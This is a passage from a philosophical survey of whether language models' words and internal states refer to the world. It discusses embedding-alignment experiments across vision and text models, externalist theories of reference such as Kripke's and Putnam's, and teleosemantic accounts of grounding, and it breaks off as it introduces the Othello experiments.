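The argument doesn't depend on what the events are. Huh and colleagues allow an event to be anything that links matching observations, and it needs no physical meaning beyond that. Screenshots from a fantasy game and a written log of the same game could therefore share a PMI table, even though the things they describe don't exist.

### How similar are the two structures?

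To test the hypothesis on real models, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten closest pictures according to a vision model and the ten captions closest to its own according to a language model. If three of those captions belong to three of those pictures, the picture's score is 0.3. Chance would give an average of about 0.01.

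Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest average score was only 0.16, meaning that the models shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

The agreement between vision and language models also varies a lot from picture to picture. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) rotated the embeddings of four vision models onto each other and measured how far apart the models placed each picture. For the pictures on which the vision models agreed most, the match with language models was up to twice as good as for the others. The team has not yet identified what these pictures have in common.

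### Matching words with pictures

The captions in these tests show which text goes with which picture. Pairing text with pictures from the two structures alone is harder, as in the example of matching three unknown words to dogs, wolves and trucks.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes two early attempts. Roads and Love made separate embeddings of text, pictures and audio recordings by counting which things occur together in each. They scored each possible pairing of concepts between two embeddings by how well the similarities in one correlated with those in the other, and found that the right pairing stood out more as the number of concepts grew. This makes sense because every new concept adds similarities that a wrong pairing is unlikely to reproduce.

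Aho and colleagues used the same idea to model how children learn words. Their simulated learner starts with some words already linked to pictures, then has to match two new words with two new pictures. If "dog" and "truck" are already linked, for example, it can match "wolf" with whichever new picture is more like the dog. It was right roughly 80% of the time with about 21 concepts already linked and about 90% of the time with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better when it learned concepts in the order children do than in a random order.

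These experiments used the same kind of algorithm, GloVe, for words and for pictures. That probably helped, since Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić couldn't match English with Spanish when they used different algorithms for the two languages.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, matched images to text using pretrained vision and language models, without any known image-text pairs. For each of ten classes, such as cats and airplanes, they averaged the embeddings of its photographs and, separately, of several phrases naming it. They then checked every possible pairing of image averages with text averages and chose the one that made the distances within the two sets most similar. DINOv2, a vision model trained without text or labels, gave the best results. With one language model, it matched 80% of the classes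 correctly on the CIFAR-10 dataset, and with another, it matched all ten on a similar dataset. Random pairing would match 10% correctly on average.

People had already sorted those photographs into classes, so Schnaus and colleagues also had a program sort them. It grouped the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten clusters by similarity, and the researchers matched the clusters with the ten class names. The best combination of models named 51.1% of the photographs correctly, and the other combinations named between 27% and 45% correctly. These results are far from reliable but well above chance. The system never received a labelled photograph, though the researchers still supplied the number of clusters and the list of names.

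The method worked for only some larger sets of classes. Schnaus and colleagues found these sets by looking for classes for which the distances between photographs were most similar to the distances between names, which requires knowing the correct pairs. The result therefore shows that well-matched sets of up to about 40 classes exist, but not that someone could find them without already knowing the pairs.

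### Learning the match from examples

Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, did provide known pairs. For each concept, they averaged a vision model's embeddings of many photographs and, separately, a language model's embeddings of the matching word in Wikipedia sentences. They used 70% of the concepts to find the rotation that best mapped the image embeddings onto the matching word embeddings, then tested it on the rest. This is the same Procrustes method that works for bilingual dictionaries.

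There were 79,059 words to choose from. With the best pair of models, the right word was among the 100 closest for 64% of concepts, among the ten closest for about a third, and the closest for about one in twenty. When the researchers shuffled the words' embeddings, the right word was among the 100 closest less than 1% of the time. Larger language models gave better results. Results were also much better for words with a single meaning than for words with four or more (57% against 25%), presumably because averaging over sentences mixes the meanings.

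Li and colleagues argue that the world is the only thing the two kinds of model have in common. The best vision model had learned to sort photographs into categories that people chose, which weakens this argument. But a model that had only learned to fill in missing parts of photographs still reached about 55% with the same language model. Even then, people decided what to photograph and which photographs belonged to each concept, so the two sources were not fully independent.

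Li and colleagues use the result against a lesser-known thought experiment by Bender and Koller, in which a model learns from English text and from photographs that aren't linked to the text. The model then has to answer questions about a new photograph, such as "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" Bender and Koller expect it to fail. Li and colleagues reply that if the representations of text and images have similar structures, a simple rotation can connect them.

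The reply is only partly successful, because the researchers needed known pairs to find the rotation. They tried Conneau's and Artetxe's methods for matching languages without a dictionary, but these failed on words and pictures. The methods could improve a rotation that was already roughly correct, so some of the difficulty seems to be in searching for the rotation, as with Finnish. Finding the right word for a picture of a dog is also much easier than counting how many dogs are jumping.

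### Translating between text models

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had more success without known pairs, but with two models of text. As with separately trained word embeddings, two models' coordinates for the same passage normally don't match. The researchers trained a program called vec2vec to translate between them, using a million passages for each model, with no passage in both sets.

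The program converts embeddings from both models into a shared space and from there into either model's own space. Training rewards it for three things: producing translations that pass for real embeddings, as in Conneau's method; recovering the original embedding after translating it to the other model's space and back; and preserving the similarities between passages. Without the reward for preserving similarities, the program found almost no correct matches.

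The average cosine similarity between a translated embedding and the correct one was as high as 0.92. But that figure comes from two models built on the same base network, BERT, and the correct match was already the closest embedding before translation. For models with different base networks, the similarities were between 0.74 and 0.87.

Cosines are also a poor guide here. For one pair of models, vec2vec had a cosine of 0.87 and a simpler matching method had 0.85. Yet vec2vec picked the correct passage from 8,192 candidates 93% of the time, while the simpler method almost never did. Across all pairs with different base networks, vec2vec was right at least 82% of the time, while accuracy without translation was no better than chance. These matching rates are much stronger evidence of a common structure than the 0.92 cosine.

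Jha and colleagues say their result supports a strong version of the Platonic hypothesis. It is closer to the results on bilingual dictionaries, since both models learned from text, and much of that text was probably similar. They also tried CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, but used only its embeddings of text. The share of correct matches with CLIP ranged from almost zero to 72%.

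### What the measurements missed

In 2026, several groups re-examined the original comparison between pictures and captions. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways larger models can look more alike than smaller ones when they are not.

One involves measures of overall similarity, such as *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). CKA takes a table of the similarities between all the pictures and a matching table for the captions, adjusts both for their averages, and calculates the cosine between them. When embeddings are long and there are few items, even unrelated tables get a fairly high score. Larger models usually have longer embeddings, which raises their scores.

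The other problem is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best result. A model with 30 layers and one with 40 have 1,200 pairs to compare, and the highest of 1,200 chance scores will be well above their average.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer go with their pictures, and calculate the best score again. Repeating this many times gives a threshold, c, that shuffled data rarely exceeds. The corrected score is

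(s − c) / (1 − c)

where s is the original score, and anything below the threshold counts as zero. For example, a score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125.

After this correction, the rise in CKA and similar measures with model size largely disappeared. The models' nearest neighbours still matched, but the distances to those neighbours did not. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only on which things are close to each other.

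Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours match closely. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, two models may agree that a photograph of a car is closest to another photograph of a car because there are no better options. With millions of pictures, the vision model can find a car seen from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are reasonable, but they no longer match. The researchers kept the original 1,024 pictures and searched for their neighbours in larger and larger collections:

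| Neighbours compared | Among 1,024 items | Among 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| ten closest | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| closest only | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Agreement between two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, stayed stable. Agreement between vision and language models also stayed stable if the researchers always compared the closest 1% of the collection. But 1% of 15 million items is 150,000, so this shows only that the models agree on rough categories. Agreement also fell when pictures had several valid captions. Better language models had tended to agree more with vision models, but this trend levelled off with recent language models.

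### Which structure do they share?

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 try to work out what the models agree on. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers the whole collection and depends on exact distances. The paper therefore tests a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores exact distances.

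This measure uses a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the shortest total length that connects every item to every other, directly or through other items. The researchers made one tree for the pictures and one for the captions, and counted the links they shared. Agreement on links rose with model size even after Gröger's correction. When the researchers also required the links to have similar lengths, agreement fell and the trend flattened for both trees and nearest neighbours. They conclude that models converge on which things are related across the whole collection, but much less on exact distances.

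*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that these studies disagree partly because some use stricter tests than others. If two models agree on all distances, they must also agree on which items are closest, but the reverse isn't true. Huh and colleagues' idealised argument predicts agreement on all distances, but their evidence comes from the much weaker test of whether models share nearest neighbours.

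Shi's group also questions the newer results. Every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up about 88% of those shared by the picture and caption trees. The tree measure therefore mostly repeats the neighbour score. The group also attributes the fall in Koepke's scores at least partly to the size of the collection, because an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger one. Koepke and colleagues would largely agree, since they use the same point to argue that the original test was too coarse.

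The more important objection is that Gröger's correction may remove a real trend. It subtracts the chance level of the best score over all layers, which can itself rise with model size. For one family of language models, the correction changed the trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When the comparison used a fixed layer instead, either halfway through the language model or at its end, the corrected trend kept its original direction. It is therefore still unclear whether models are converging on the same overall structure.

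These studies are all consistent with pictures and text sharing some structure. That structure seems detailed enough to rule out an interpretation on which "dog" applies to trucks, but perhaps not to distinguish one make of car from another. A stronger match might still be possible, since a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, though Koepke and colleagues report that richer captions did not produce fine-grained agreement.

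### Dogs and dragons

Even a perfect match would leave open what the shared structure is about. Akhil Ramidi and Kevin Scharp, who wrote *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, separate five claims that discussions of the Platonic hypothesis often run together:

1. Embeddings of different languages and kinds of data share a structure.
2. They share more of it as models develop.
3. The shared structure represents the world accurately.
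4. It is becoming more accurate.
5. It represents reality at its most fundamental level.

Ramidi and Scharp defend the claim that there is a shared structure but reject the claim about fundamental reality. Their best example is the word "dragon", for which the structures match even though dragons don't exist. The word is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English embeddings and to "serpente" and "monstro" in Portuguese ones, and pictures of dragons are close to pictures of serpents and monsters.

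Other words describe real things in ways that depend on our conventions. If the temperature rises from 5°C to 10°C, someone might say it is twice as hot, but in Fahrenheit the same rise is from 41 to 50 degrees. Two models could therefore represent "twice as hot" in the same way even though the phrase reflects our choice of scale rather than a fact about the weather.

This is a good argument against inferring what reality is fundamentally like from a match between embeddings, but Huh and colleagues don't need such a strong claim. *The Concept of Representation in ML* suggests a more modest reading, that models converge on the statistics of whatever produces their data.

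That reading still doesn't explain what makes a representation about one thing rather than another. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without such an explanation, researchers risk mistaking a chance correlation for a representation.

Ramidi and Scharp think the shared structure can help explain why a model's words have meaning. People often see dogs and leads together, so they write about them together and photograph them together, and the embeddings of text and pictures come to have similar patterns. On their account, a model's words have meaning because they co-occur in the right patterns and the world caused those patterns in the right way.

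They apply this to Bender and Koller's octopus. If the octopus had a camera, it could make embeddings of what it saw and try different ways of matching them with the islanders' words. Once it had identified some words, it could use the same match to produce a picture of a coconut, even if it had never seen one. The experiments offer some support for this, but so far matching without known pairs has worked only for small or carefully chosen sets of classes. The example also depends on the octopus's pictures already being about things, and Coelho Mollo and Millière would ask what makes them about anything, as they do about the visual representations in Harnad's theory.

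The proposal also has difficulty with "dragon" because, as with "unicorn", the match can't explain why the word doesn't refer to real animals while "dog" does. Ramidi and Scharp can explain this with the other half of their account, because real dogs helped to cause what people wrote and photographed, whereas texts and pictures of dragons came from stories and imagination.

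## Can a model's words refer because human speakers' words do?

A model's word "dog" may refer to dogs because the word's history leads back to real dogs, even though the structure of the model's embeddings can't explain the reference. This is a form of externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on its history and surroundings, not only on what is in the user's head. Kripke and Putnam developed externalism to explain how people can refer to things they know almost nothing about. If they were right, a language model's lack of contact with dogs may matter less than it seems.

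### Names and ignorance

Many philosophers used to think that a name refers to whoever best fits the information speakers associate with it. "Aristotle", for example, would refer to the man who taught Alexander and wrote the *Nicomachean Ethics*.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain the problem with an example in Kripke's style. Luke reads a single sentence about a mathematician he has never heard of: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He texts this to a friend, but Kurt Gödel proved it. If "Peano" referred to whoever fits Luke's information, his text would be a true statement about Gödel, when it is actually a false statement about Peano.

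Mandelkern and Linzen argue that Luke's "Peano" doesn't mean "the man whose contemporaries called him Peano" either, because that description could also be false of Peano. Luke's text would still be about Peano even if Peano's and Gödel's contemporaries had called them both "Georg Kreisel" and people had only later started calling them "Peano" and "Gödel".

In Kripke's alternative, presented in the lectures published as *Naming and Necessity*, someone first fixes what a name refers to, by pointing or by giving a description, and speakers then pass the name along a chain. For example, parents name a baby and talk about it to their friends, who use the name with other people. Someone far down the chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman without being able to tell him apart from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist.

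Kripke called this account of names a picture rather than a theory, and it has exceptions. "Santa Claus" goes back to a real saint but now names a fictional character. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and became the name of the island through a misunderstanding. Evans therefore proposed that a name refers to the main source of the information people associate with it, which for "Madagascar" is now the island.

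### Water, elms and beeches

Putnam made a similar argument about words for natural kinds. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids around the people who used it.

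Kripke thought "gold" worked in much the same way. We can imagine someone introducing the word as a name for whatever substance makes up almost all the items in a certain pile. "Almost all" allows for a little fool's gold in the pile.

Twin Earth also shows that text alone may not reveal what its words refer to. If people on the two planets had written exactly the same books, two models trained on them from the same initial weights would be identical, and no relation between words could show which liquid either model's "water" was about. An externalist can say that the two models' words still refer to different liquids, just as the writers' words do.

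In Putnam's other example, many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", they are wrong. Their word "beech" refers to beeches partly because they defer to experts who can tell the difference. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour.

### Ants in the sand

Mandelkern and Linzen apply these ideas to language models by comparing Luke with some ants. At a picnic, the ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, a text arrives from Luke with the same words. The trail isn't about anyone, although a person could read it as a sentence. Luke's text is about Peano because the name he uses goes back to Peano through other people's use of it. Knowledge can't explain the difference, since neither the ants nor Luke has any real knowledge of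 Peano.

Suppose a model trains on the sentence Luke read and produces a similar one. Bender and Koller argued that form alone can't determine what a word refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the training text consists of forms with "particular histories of referential use". These histories can determine what the words refer to even if the model can't access them, just as Luke doesn't need to know where his word came from.

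They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. That depends on whether a model belongs to a speech community in the right way, and they take its fairly ordinary conversation as some evidence that it does. If membership also requires drawing the usual inferences, such as that a beech is a tree, models should have little trouble, because they are best at learning relations between words.

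Their last example is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, and whose only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He learns to write messages like "Get me out of here!" and can tell people that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Most people would probably agree that he has referred to Peano. This is a good argument against requiring sensory contact with the things one talks about. But Izzy also seems to want to get out, and a sceptic could accept that his words refer because he means something by them, while denying that a model means anything.

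### Does joining a chain take an intention?

Kripke added a condition that seems to exclude language models. He thought that when people learn a name, they must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition, so they haven't continued the chain that leads to the emperor.

Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that models meet the purpose of this condition even if they have no intentions or other mental states. The argument goes roughly like this:

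1. A name refers to its bearer if its user has joined a chain of uses that goes back to the bearer.
2. Joining the chain requires something that keeps the user's later uses in line with earlier ones. For people, this is usually an intention they form when they learn the name.
3. After that, people use names mostly automatically. The reference stays the same unless they decide to use the name differently.
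4. The original intention matters because it keeps the reference constant, so another mechanism that does this would also be enough.
5. Pretraining is such a mechanism, because it makes a model use words as its training text does.
6. A model without intentions can't decide to use a name differently.
7. So the names in a model's output refer to the same things as in its training text.

Koch extends this to words like "water" and "gold". A model can't introduce such a word by pointing at a sample, but it can inherit the word from people who did. The same goes for other words that apply to anything of the same type as certain samples, including social terms like "money". On this account, Bender and Koller's octopus could refer to coconuts without being able to pick one out.

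Koch thinks Evans's theory gives a similar result. The theory was about what people believe, but a model's statistics about the words around a name could count as information too. This adapts Cappelen and Dever's idea, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), that externalist theories should not depend on features that only happen to be true of human speakers.

Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, replies that Koch overlooks implicit intentions, like the ones that guide us when we walk or eat. People may not think about reference when they say "Obama", but if a speaker told us she hadn't intended to refer to anyone, we would doubt that she had referred to Obama. Green also doubts that models use words "in just the same way" as their training text, as Koch puts it. A person can call a beach ball red because she sees it, but models that lack perception can't. The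 training text also contains apologies and warnings, and Green notes that Koch doesn't credit models with the sophistication needed to apologize or warn.

The point about seeing is weak, because Koch's argument requires only that a word keep its reference, not that a model do everything people do with the word. Blind people can also talk about red things without seeing them. A more serious problem is that training directly rewards a model for predicting the next word, not for keeping track of whom a name refers to. A model that does one usually does the other, but it can also merge two people with the same name into one biography, and then it is unclear which chain its use of the name continues.

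Green nevertheless agrees that models' words have meaning. He relies on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a *phatic act*, which is producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Someone who doesn't know Swahili could say "Mbwa anabweka" ("the dog barks") while treating the first word as a noun and the second as a verb. "Mbwa" would still refer to dogs, even though the speaker doesn't know it. If dust settled in the shape of the same letters, there would be no words. Language models are clearly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words have their usual meanings. His argument also covers words like "and", which Koch's argument about names and kinds doesn't.

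Green's standard is very low, since Winograd's SHRDLU would probably meet it too. Harnad could accept that SHRDLU prints English words with English meanings and still call those meanings parasitic. Some philosophers would reject even Green's modest conclusion. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) describes a view, assembled from several philosophers' work, that we can't say which words a speaker produced, let alone what the words mean, without knowing what the speaker intended to communicate.

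### The bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if someone produces them with the right intentions, and that language models don't have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a baseball bat, and everyone else can see this and assumes she is talking about the baseball bat. They think what she said is false, even though the obvious interpretation would make it true. If they are right, her intention determines what "bat" meant.

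They then extend this to all words. Any set of marks could belong to countless possible languages, so something has to connect a speaker's words with one language's conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but could be about the trunk of a car in Britain. The intention can be unconscious. It is enough that Sita has a concept of the animal and that a thought containing this concept explains why she says "bat".

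Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that language models have nothing like this. A model starts with tokens instead of words, and many tokens, such as "ea", aren't units of meaning. The same kind of network can also process proteins or brain scans, and they doubt that anything in it marks its data as language. Training rewards only the prediction of tokens. Programs also choose the next token partly at random, so the same question can get contradictory answers.

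They also say that a model uses one vector for "bat", whichever sense is meant. That is true of the embedding it starts with, but a transformer changes this embedding to fit the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research showing that the later vectors for an ambiguous word form a separate cluster for each sense. These vectors could distinguish "kiwi" the fruit from "kiwi" the bird without appeal to a speaker's intentions, though not in a context as unhelpful as "Kim won't eat the kiwi".

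Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of implicit intentions may support the view that a model's words can refer. If an implicit intention needs only a representation that corresponds to a word's meaning and explains the speaker's words, some models seem to have something similar. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" instead of the opposite of "small". Piantadosi and Hill argue that internal states with conceptual roles give a model's words a kind of intent, because the states cause the output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that such states could have many interpretations too. Their case then depends on whether a model's internal states represent anything, and we can't settle that by looking at how tokens work.

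In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) set a more demanding standard for communicative intentions, which they think are fairly stable and fit rationally with a person's beliefs and other plans. They doubted that the models of the time had such intentions. But that standard seems too high for reference, since a small child can refer to the moon without having a stable set of plans.

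### Why history and conceptual roles might not be enough

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can refer to things they know little about, but deny that this makes intentions unnecessary. In their version of the Peano story, a student called Lucy acquires a concept of Peano from a web page, and this concept explains her later use of his name. If she also named her aardvark "Peano", she would have two concepts, and the one she was using would determine whether she was talking about the man or the aardvark. A general intention to speak like everyone else couldn't determine which one she was talking about.

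Hattiangadi and Schoubye also discuss Cappelen and Dever's proposal that a system's word refers to the main causal source of the information it received in training. Suppose the boxer Muhammad Ali is the main source of a model's vector for "Muhammad", a name shared by millions of people. When the model tells another Muhammad his credit score, it would be referring to the boxer. This is a good objection to any theory that gives each vector a single referent. But the customer's name would normally be in the prompt or the bank's records, so a shorter causal chain leads to the right Muhammad. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's broader objection is that everything has causes, and most effects don't represent them.

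Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply to conceptual role theory using the word "and", which seems to be an easy case for the theory because it doesn't refer to an object. On this theory, a system means "and" if it infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers A, or B, from "A and B". They point out that an electronic AND gate has the same structure. It outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, but 1 and 0 could stand for true and false, bright and dim, or high and low voltage. The structure doesn't even determine which logical word the gate stands for, because the same gate computes "or" if 1 means "false" and 0 means "true".

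The word "and" has its logical meaning only if it joins things that can be true or false, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye have already argued that models' sentences can't be true or false. This is a good argument against the view that conceptual role alone is enough for meaning, and it is close to Newman's objection. But it doesn't refute the view that the sentences joined by "and" get their meaning from their history.

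If the outputs are meaningless, their usefulness needs an explanation. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers that a bat can. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that "bat" has no meaning here, but that the reader treats the answer as if a competent speaker had written it and chooses the interpretation most likely to provide knowledge. They call this *ersatz meaning*. This account explains how people can learn from a chatbot, but it also implies, implausibly, that the chatbot never says anything false, even when it outputs "Peano proved Gödel's theorem."

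People who think meaning requires intentions agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning, although the photocopier has no intentions, because the copy preserves what Carson wrote. The intentions can therefore be those of the person who first wrote the words, and the question is whether training preserves enough of what people wrote for a model's words to refer too. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have suggested that it does, because a model is causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible.

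Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose texts are identical to English texts but have completely different meanings. A model trained on those texts would be the same as one trained on English, so they conclude that models are sensitive only to statistics. But a photocopier would also produce the same copy whatever the letters meant, and Luke's brain would be the same if history had swapped the names of Peano and Gödel everywhere, including in what he read. If the thought experiment showed that the model's words had no inherited meaning, it would show the same about the words on the photocopy.

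### Consumers of names, and designers' intentions

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks the debate has relied too much on theories about what gives mental states their content. Since chatbots produce language, Grindrod prefers to ask what makes a use of language meaningful, and argues that it can be meaningful without a mental state that has content.

One answer draws on Evans's later distinction between a name's *producers*, who deal with its bearer and can add new information, and its *consumers*, who use the name by relying on information already in circulation. Everyone alive today is a consumer of "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name they use. They can often work out, for example, that the names in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS" belong to a person, a place and an organisation. But Evans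 also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice of using a name, and Grindrod's version leaves out this requirement.

Another answer comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who explains a word's meaning by its history of reproduction, somewhat as biologists explain what a heart is for. People keep using a word because it does something useful for speakers and listeners. A new use belongs to the same lineage if this usefulness helps explain why it occurred. The usefulness of words helps explain a language model's output, because training has made the model sensitive to when and why people use each word, but it doesn't explain the ants' trail. Grindrod thinks the output of a program that looks only at the previous word wouldn't belong to the lineage, because the program's analysis is too shallow. But people's reasons for using words shape that program's statistics too, so it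 isn't obvious where to draw the line.

Wheeler also thinks that models' words refer, but not through chains of speakers. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler argues that training treats posts only as data about sequences of words. Wheeler compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, which wouldn't make someone part of Kant's conversation. The argument relies partly on ChatGPT's own descriptions of how it works, which are weak evidence. The comparison also leaves out how much a model learns about what the posts discuss.

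Wheeler thinks a model's words get their reference from the people who design the system. In Wheeler's example, a father and son, both called Samuel, share an e-mail account, and their bank's computer sends each of them automatic messages addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. Similarly, a thermostat's display of "The temperature is 70.3 F" can be true because its designers built it to give true readings. ChatGPT's designers built it to give true answers, so its sentences can be true or false, whereas the output of an identical model that came into existence by accident would not state anything.

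But the thermostat's designers connected its display to a sensor, and the bank connected each "Samuel" to a customer's record. Nobody at OpenAI made any such connection for Peano. The designers' general aim to produce true sentences can be about Peano only if his name already refers to him, which it does because mathematicians and teachers have used it. Wheeler accepts that the meaning depends on people having written the posts. The designers' intentions may explain why a chatbot's sentence counts as an answer, but not why it is about Peano.

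### Reference in the words or in the model

Koch, Green, Grindrod and Wheeler argue that a model's words can refer to things even if the model has no humanlike thoughts about those things, and Mandelkern and Linzen see no convincing reason to deny it. That seems right, at least for ordinary words in ordinary contexts. A chatbot's false sentence about Peano is more like Luke's text than the ants' trail, because his name appears in it as a result of people writing about him.

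But even a very simple machine can produce words that refer in this way. If a program prints random sentences from an encyclopedia, its "Peano" also refers to Peano, though nothing in the program is about him except the stored text. Most of these writers limit their claims accordingly. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the words refer, not whether the model does, and Koch draws the same distinction.

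The chains also don't explain names that a model invents, such as a name for a character in a story or for a method it has just described, because no earlier speaker used that name for that thing. Koch allows that a model could introduce a name by giving a description. But on Kripke's picture, someone has to stipulate that the name refers to whatever fits the description, which looks like the kind of intention Koch assumes models lack.

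Harnad would say that inherited reference is parasitic on people. Dependence on other people can't be an objection by itself, since Luke's use of "Peano" depends on them too. Luke differs from a model in that he also has a thought about Peano, which his text expresses. Externalism gives no reason to think that an indirect connection to Peano prevents a model's internal state for "Peano" from being about him. But the history of a public word doesn't by itself give content to a state inside its user. Millière and Buckner suggest that an inherited causal link may not be enough unless learning or selection has also given the state a function that involves the world.

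## Does training make a model's internal states represent the world?

The history of the name "Peano" can explain why a chatbot's sentence is about the mathematician, but not how the chatbot's internal states could be about anything. Many philosophers try to explain this with *teleosemantics*, a family of theories on which a state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to carry information about.

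### Frogs and flies

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for a 2026 conference, gives a standard example of teleosemantics. A certain kind of activity in a frog's brain occurs when a fly is nearby. This activity helped the frog's ancestors reproduce because it carried information about flies, so carrying that information is now its function. According to this theory, the activity represents flies because it has that function.

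Carrying information would not be enough for a state to represent something, because it leaves no room for error. If the same activity occurs in a frog's brain for flies and for small dark pellets, it carries the information that one or the other is nearby, which is true whenever the activity occurs. But a function can fail. A heart still has the function of pumping blood even when it stops. When a frog snaps at a pellet, its brain activity misrepresents the pellet as a fly, because frogs have this activity today thanks to the flies their ancestors caught.

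History also separates functions from side effects. The sound of a heartbeat tells a doctor something about the patient, but hearts didn't spread because of the sound.

But a state's history doesn't always settle exactly what it represents. Most of the small dark things that moved near the frog's ancestors were flies, and flies were food, so philosophers still argue about whether the frog's neural activity represents flies, food or small dark moving things. A similar question arises for language models, because a state that carries information about dogs also carries information about the word "dog".

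### What could training select?

The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which Coelho Mollo and Millière published in February 2026, applies teleosemantics to language models. On their view, an internal state has referential grounding if it meets two conditions:

- **Information:** the state has the right causal and informational relations to something in the world.
- **Selection:** a history of selection has given the state the function of carrying this information.

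Coelho Mollo and Millière think text can provide the information, because the people who write it live in the world and write about it. The link is indirect, but people also learn about quarks and ancient cities through books and instruments. In a 2026 blog post about the paper, they concede that a language model differs substantially from an animal because it depends entirely on such indirect links.

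Their main argument about selection concerns fine-tuning. Developers train chatbots to give accurate answers, and accuracy depends on the world. Suppose a model has an internal state that is active for places in Australia and helps it answer questions about them. If fine-tuning preserves or strengthens this state because it leads to correct answers, the state acquires the function of carrying information about Australia. Having this function means the state can also be wrong. For example, if it becomes active when someone asks about Vienna, the model has misrepresented Vienna as a place in Australia.

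One difficulty is that human raters reward answers they *believe* are accurate. If most of them thought Sydney was Australia's capital, training would favour "Sydney". Truth and the raters' approval usually go together during training, so, as with the frog, it isn't obvious which of them the model's states have the function of tracking. The difficulty is smaller when a computer checks the answers, because a program that crashes fails the check whatever anyone believes about it.

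It is also hard to show that fine-tuning selected a particular state. Most of what a chatbot represents about Australia probably comes from pretraining, and fine-tuning may have left it alone. *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) therefore separates whether a mechanism contributes to success now from whether training kept it for that reason. Researchers can test whether it contributes now by switching it off, but they need evidence about the training itself to find out why it was kept. Quigley and Maynard tried their audit on a simple simulated agent and a set of pretrained word vectors. In both cases they found evidence that the mechanism contributed to success, but they couldn't establish why training had kept it.

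Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that training a model to predict text may sometimes be enough to make its internal states represent the world, without fine-tuning. They find this most plausible in areas with strict rules, such as board games, where a model that keeps track of the board can predict the next move better.

If they are right, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A text-only model can meet both conditions, while a model that receives images might represent only patterns of pixels unless its training gave its states a further function. Attaching a language model to a robot doesn't provide grounding either if the model only translates spoken commands into instructions for a separate controller, because the robot's movements played no part in shaping the model's states. Harnad also thinks a camera isn't enough,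 but he thinks the model needs the capacity to act.

### Othello without a board

The best evidence that learning to predict sequences can make a model's internal states represent the world comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs across the board, which change with every move.

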